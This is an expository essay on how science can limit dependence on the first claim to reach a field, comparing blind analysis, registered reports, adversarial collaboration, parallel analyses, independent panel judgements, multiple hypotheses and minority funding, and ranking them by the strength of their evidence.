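Researchers can limit how much later work depends on the first claim to reach their field, even though they cannot choose which claim that is. A claim can spread through individual judgement, copying, selection by journals and funders, or shared methods and data. Each remedy blocks only some of these routes, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

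### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis protects individual judgement. Barlow notes in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* that experimenters who don't know their result can't use its agreement with their expectations as a reason to stop looking for mistakes. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example from 1932. Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he couldn't calculate without knowing an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle roughly 340 degrees and didn't measure it exactly until he was ready to publish.

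Physicists now often use software to add a *hidden offset*. Suppose the accepted value of a quantity is 100, and a team's data, correctly analysed, would give 106.

1. Before anyone calculates a result, a computer draws a random number, say −37, and keeps it secret. The possible offsets must cover a range wide enough to include earlier measurements and predictions.
2. The program adds this number to every result it displays, so the team sees 69 when the real result is 106.
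3. The team selects data, corrects errors and estimates uncertainties as usual. If a correction raises the real result from 103 to 106, the display rises from 66 to 69. The team can see how much the correction matters, but not whether it moves the result towards 100 or away from it.
4. When the team agrees that the analysis is finished, it fixes the method, removes the offset and publishes the result.

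Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, trace the hidden offset to KTeV, an experiment on a tiny difference between matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, so the team had more than one number to lean towards. It drew the offset from a range 30 to 60 times as wide as the precision it wanted. The computer also either reversed the sign of the result or left it unchanged, without showing which, so nobody could tell whether a correction raised or lowered the answer. The team removed the offset a week before it announced the result.

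Even a slight bias in selecting data can produce a false discovery. In an example from Klein and Roodman, 2,500 uninteresting events pass through ten filters, each of which should keep 90 per cent of the events that reach it, so about 870 should survive. If physicists adjust each filter to keep 1 per cent more events than it should, about 960 survive. The excess is three times the expected random variation, which particle physicists conventionally call "evidence" for a new effect. Klein and Roodman add that it would not be easy to find ten filters with so large a bias.

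### Fairbank's fractional charges

William Fairbank's search for free quarks at Stanford University provided a striking test of blinding. In 1977, after twelve years of work, his group reported fractional charges on two levitated niobium balls, according to Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977). Charges of one third of an electron's would have been a major discovery, since nobody had found a quark on its own. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) reports that 14 of the group's 39 measurements looked fractional, and that the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested blinding the analysis by adding a random number to the data.

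Two of the original charges that Jeng lists were within one stated error of one-third of the electron's charge, but the two blind results were about seven and four errors away from it. The group's expectations had evidently influenced its calculations.

However, the blind charges were not whole numbers either, so something other than expectation was still distorting them. In 1988 members of the group reported a subtle magnetic effect that could explain the apparent fractions, according to a note in the Particle Data Group's *Quark Density − Matter Searches*. The same table lists more than forty other searches, only one of which recorded any candidates. *The Search for Stable, Massive, Elementary Particles* reports that one rival group studied about four times as much niobium and found no fractional charges. Blinding exposed the false agreement with theory, but finding the fault in the apparatus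 took further work.

### The case against routine blinding

The main objection is that researchers who hide part of their data may miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare decay in which a particle called a pion turns directly into an electron. A pion usually turns into a muon first, and the muon produces an electron about two microseconds later, so electrons from the rare decay should arrive early. An earlier experiment had found that this happened in fewer than about one in a million pion decays, and the team concentrated on reducing background. Then Richter heard that physicists at CERN had seen it in about one in ten thousand. He switched from the delayed electrons to the early ones and found a signal that "could have been seen on the first day".

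This is a fair warning about ignoring part of the data but an odd argument for open analysis, because the team had not hidden its answer behind an offset. It had planned its work around an earlier claim that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

Another objection is that systematic errors are harder to find in hidden data. KTeV had to reveal the sign early to evaluate its systematic errors, and some checks are possible only after a team has seen the result. Klein and Roodman also doubt that any blind method can work when people must inspect events one by one. A hidden offset avoids many of these problems because the team can still examine the data. *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* recommends hiding as little as possible and stresses that scientists still need judgement.

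Teams searching for something unexpected can develop their method on part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. Franklin's *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998) describes a group that tested reports of a possible new particle this way. The group adjusted its selection rules to produce the strongest peak in half of its data, then applied them to the other half, where the peak was absent. Splitting the data leaves less for the final test.

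A team can also find that its blind analysis is plainly wrong after removing the offset. Klein and Roodman recommend correcting the result before publishing it and stating which changes the team made after seeing the answer. This leaves some room for bias, but readers can see where it might have entered.

BABAR, a large particle-physics collaboration, had reservations about blinding at first but later made it standard. Its reviewers examine an analysis before anyone sees the answer, so they can't go easier on a result they like. Klein and Roodman, who both support blinding, say the methods they describe slowed work only because people checked more carefully beforehand. Nobody seems to have compared similar experiments with and without blinding to measure how much it delays work or how many errors it prevents.

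### Measuring more precisely

Isaac argues that precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements by one method agree, can break false agreement between experiments. When Birge recommended a speed of light that was 16.5 km/s too low, an experimenter with an error of ± 15 km/s could have found the true value and still thought the two figures compatible. With an error of ± 0.25 km/s, the same gap is 66 times the error, too large to dismiss as chance.

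Precision helps because researchers can improve and check it by repeating measurements, without relying on the theory that may be wrong. Sometimes they can also turn a systematic error into random noise. When physicists measured the gravitational attraction between two gold spheres a millimetre wide, they could not calculate the pull of everything moving outside the laboratory, so they moved one sphere back and forth in a regular rhythm and looked for an attraction with the same rhythm. The other pulls then became background noise. Isaac sees blinding as the same method applied to the experimenter's bias.

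But a very precise experiment can still repeat a systematic error, as one that reused Millikan's value for the viscosity of air would have done. Precision can also start a bandwagon effect, and Birge trusted the measurements behind his value partly because they were so consistent. The better results of the late 1940s came from equipment that was both different and more precise, so it is impossible to tell from this history which mattered more. Radar engineers could also compare their distances with ground surveys.

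### Accepting papers before the results exist

*Registered reports* keep journals from selecting papers by their results. Authors submit their question, method and planned analysis before they collect data, and reviewers judge the plan. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow it. They can add other analyses if they label them as unplanned. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

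The format goes further than preregistration, in which researchers only record their plan in advance. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) points out that with a registered plan, authors can still shelve a negative result and reviewers can still reject it.

In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 registered reports. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of the standard papers had positive results, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports. If both groups had tested equally plausible ideas in the same way, this gap would mean that journals published negative results at only about 3 per cent of the rate for positive ones, far below the danger threshold of 20 per cent in Nissen and colleagues' model.

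Selection by journals probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and in standard papers they may try several analyses until one gives a positive result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that the comparison cannot separate less selective publication from fewer false positives.

*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reviews later comparisons and adds one from parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. The studies counted results differently, so comparing the two figures within a row is safer than comparing figures from different rows.

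| Field and type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, registered reports and other preregistration | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, another mixed sample | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, public registries only | About 68% | About 68% |
| Parapsychology, early registered reports (1976–92) | 8.4% | 28.4% |
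| Parapsychology, registry with strict review | 16% | 46.6% |

Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists think there is no real effect to find, and chance alone should make about 5 per cent of results positive. Strict registration brought the figure down to 16 per cent, which is much closer but still about three times too high. Wiseman and Watt suggest that some experiments may have had other faults, such as poor randomisation. They also warn that studies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Still, the pattern suggests that registration helps most when somebody reviews the plan.

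Registered reports seem to leave room for original research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports about as novel and creative as 57 standard papers, and much more rigorous. However, researchers who use registered reports must wait for review before starting the work and have less freedom to change a method that turns out badly.

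*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that publishing more results with no significant effect adds little, because such results are only an absence of evidence. This is true when an experiment is too small to detect the effect. But in the example from Nissen and colleagues, a negative result cuts the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 2.4, and several together can outweigh a positive one.

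A more serious weakness of registered reports is that reviewers still decide whether the question is interesting, so the format protects contrary results better than it protects unwelcome questions. In 1930, reviewers might well have rejected a plan to recount human chromosomes because they thought the number was already known.

### Bringing in opponents and other teams

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. This makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the test afterwards or suppress a negative result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it in a dispute about errors in reasoning about probability.

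In 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness published an adversarial collaboration in *Nature*, a joint test with 256 participants. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither theory's leading defenders gave it up. John Eccles, by contrast, gave up his electrical theory after a similarly precise test, so a clear failed prediction can sometimes be enough to change a scientist's mind. These are single cases, and nobody has shown that adversarial collaborations settle disputes faster than ordinary research. They are slow to organise, and both sides may share a mistaken assumption. They also need an opponent, which a field that has accepted its first answer may not have.

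A field can become less dependent on its first answer when several teams analyse the same data separately. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams used one dataset to ask whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If only one team had published, readers might have taken its answer as settled. The study is good evidence that analysts' choices affect the results, but it doesn't show that the average of 29 analyses is closer to the truth.

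Independent teams can also all lean towards the same expected value, so *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) does not count parallel analyses as blind. Physicists can combine parallel analysis with blinding, as they did at Fermilab, near Chicago, for a measurement of the muon's magnetism. Six groups analysed the data, each with its own software offset, and an outsider had also shifted the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. The groups removed their own offsets to compare results, but the collaboration corrected for the clock shift only after deciding to publish.

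The Fermilab result in 2021 differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. Later measurements agreed with the result, but by 2025 a revised prediction had removed most of the difference. Blinding had protected the measurement but not the theory. Similarly, adding analysts can't correct a fault in data that they all share.

### Collecting judgements before discussion

People copy less if they record their own opinions before they hear anyone else's. A panel can collect a written score from each member before discussion begins. In the information cascade model described earlier, where each person's evidence is right two times in three, people who choose in turn end up wrong 20 per cent of the time. A secret majority vote is wrong 12 per cent of the time with 11 people and about 6 per cent with 21.

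The large machine-learning trial is consistent with the idea that written reviews protect people from herding, but it had no comparison group without them. Discussion can bring a panel's members closer to agreement without making them more reliable, so a sensible chair would keep the original scores as well as the final ones.

The method requires few resources, though it can waste expertise if the panel averages the votes without discussing them. Its main weakness is that panelists can vote independently and still rely on the same first claim. For example, twenty-one cytologists voting secretly on the human chromosome number in 1940 would probably all have written 48.

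### Chamberlin's several hypotheses

Chamberlin wanted investigators to list every reasonable explanation of a phenomenon and develop them all together, before they became strongly attached to any one. He also thought that several might be partly right. In his example, glaciers, rivers and movements of the Earth's crust could all have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes. A cytologist following his rule would have checked how well each slide fitted both 46 and 48 chromosomes, and the counts of 46 would have accumulated as evidence for that number.

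The best direct evidence for considering several hypotheses at once comes from a test on a smaller scale. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car dealers and mechanics to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The price had less influence on those who were first asked why it might be wrong. The participants were experts on cars, but they were making a quick estimate, so the result does not show that scientists who consider several hypotheses for years make fewer mistakes.

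Chamberlin admitted that his method could make people hesitate. It also takes time to develop explanations that turn out to be wrong, and a scientist still has to think of the right one. The method would not have helped anyone discover Einstein's theory of gravity before he did.

### Paying for unpopular approaches

Funders can support a minority approach until better evidence arrives. In an example from Hoelzemann and colleagues, the lone explorer lost 0.6 on average while her four colleagues together gained 7.2, so a grant of slightly more than 0.6 would cover her loss and cost far less than her colleagues gained.

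Her chance of finding the best project was 20 per cent. With the rest of the example unchanged, the attempt is worthwhile for her only if that chance is at least 22.5 per cent, but it is worthwhile for the group as a whole at 9 per cent. Between these figures, a grant can persuade somebody to do work that benefits everyone. Below 9 per cent, the group loses more from failed attempts than it gains from occasional successes. Real funders have to guess the chance, and supporters of a minority approach will usually guess high.

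Early ulcer research shows how hard it can be to choose which work on an unpopular idea to fund. In the 1940s, a funder who wanted research on the bacterial explanation to continue might have supported Edward Rosenow, whose theory led surgeons to remove people's teeth and tonsils. Paying for careful searches of the stomach for bacteria would have been better, but that is much easier to see now. A funder can reduce the risk by supporting cheap tests of an unpopular idea before supporting treatments based on it.

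The support for this remedy comes mainly from models and from the online game with hidden gems. Nobody has randomly assigned whole fields to receive money for minority approaches, and it would take decades to learn whether the money had helped.

### Which remedies have the strongest evidence?

The ranking below is a judgement about how well the evidence supports each remedy, not how useful the remedy might be.

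| Rank | Remedy | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blind analysis | Hiding the result prevents people from steering towards it; Fairbank's charges changed | A comparison of similar experiments with and without blinding |
| 2 | Registered reports | Several comparisons, most with fewer positive results | Random assignment |
| 3 | Judgements before discussion | Models and studies of panels | Tests on long scientific disputes |
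| 4 | Several hypotheses | Experiments on considering the opposite | Tests on working scientists over years |
| 5 | Several teams on one dataset | Clear evidence that analyses differ | Evidence that combining them gives truer answers |
| 6 | Greater precision | Historical cases such as the speed of light | A way to separate precision from new methods |
| 7 | Adversarial collaboration | A few detailed cases | A comparison with ordinary research |
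| 8 | Funding minority approaches | Models and an online game | Results from real funding programmes |

The order of the first two, registered reports and blind analysis, is debatable. Registered reports have far more data behind them, but those data don't establish why the results differ. Blind analysis has little comparative data, but its central claim hardly needs any, since people cannot aim for a number they cannot see. The lower ranks are less certain still, and a single good trial could move any of them up several places.
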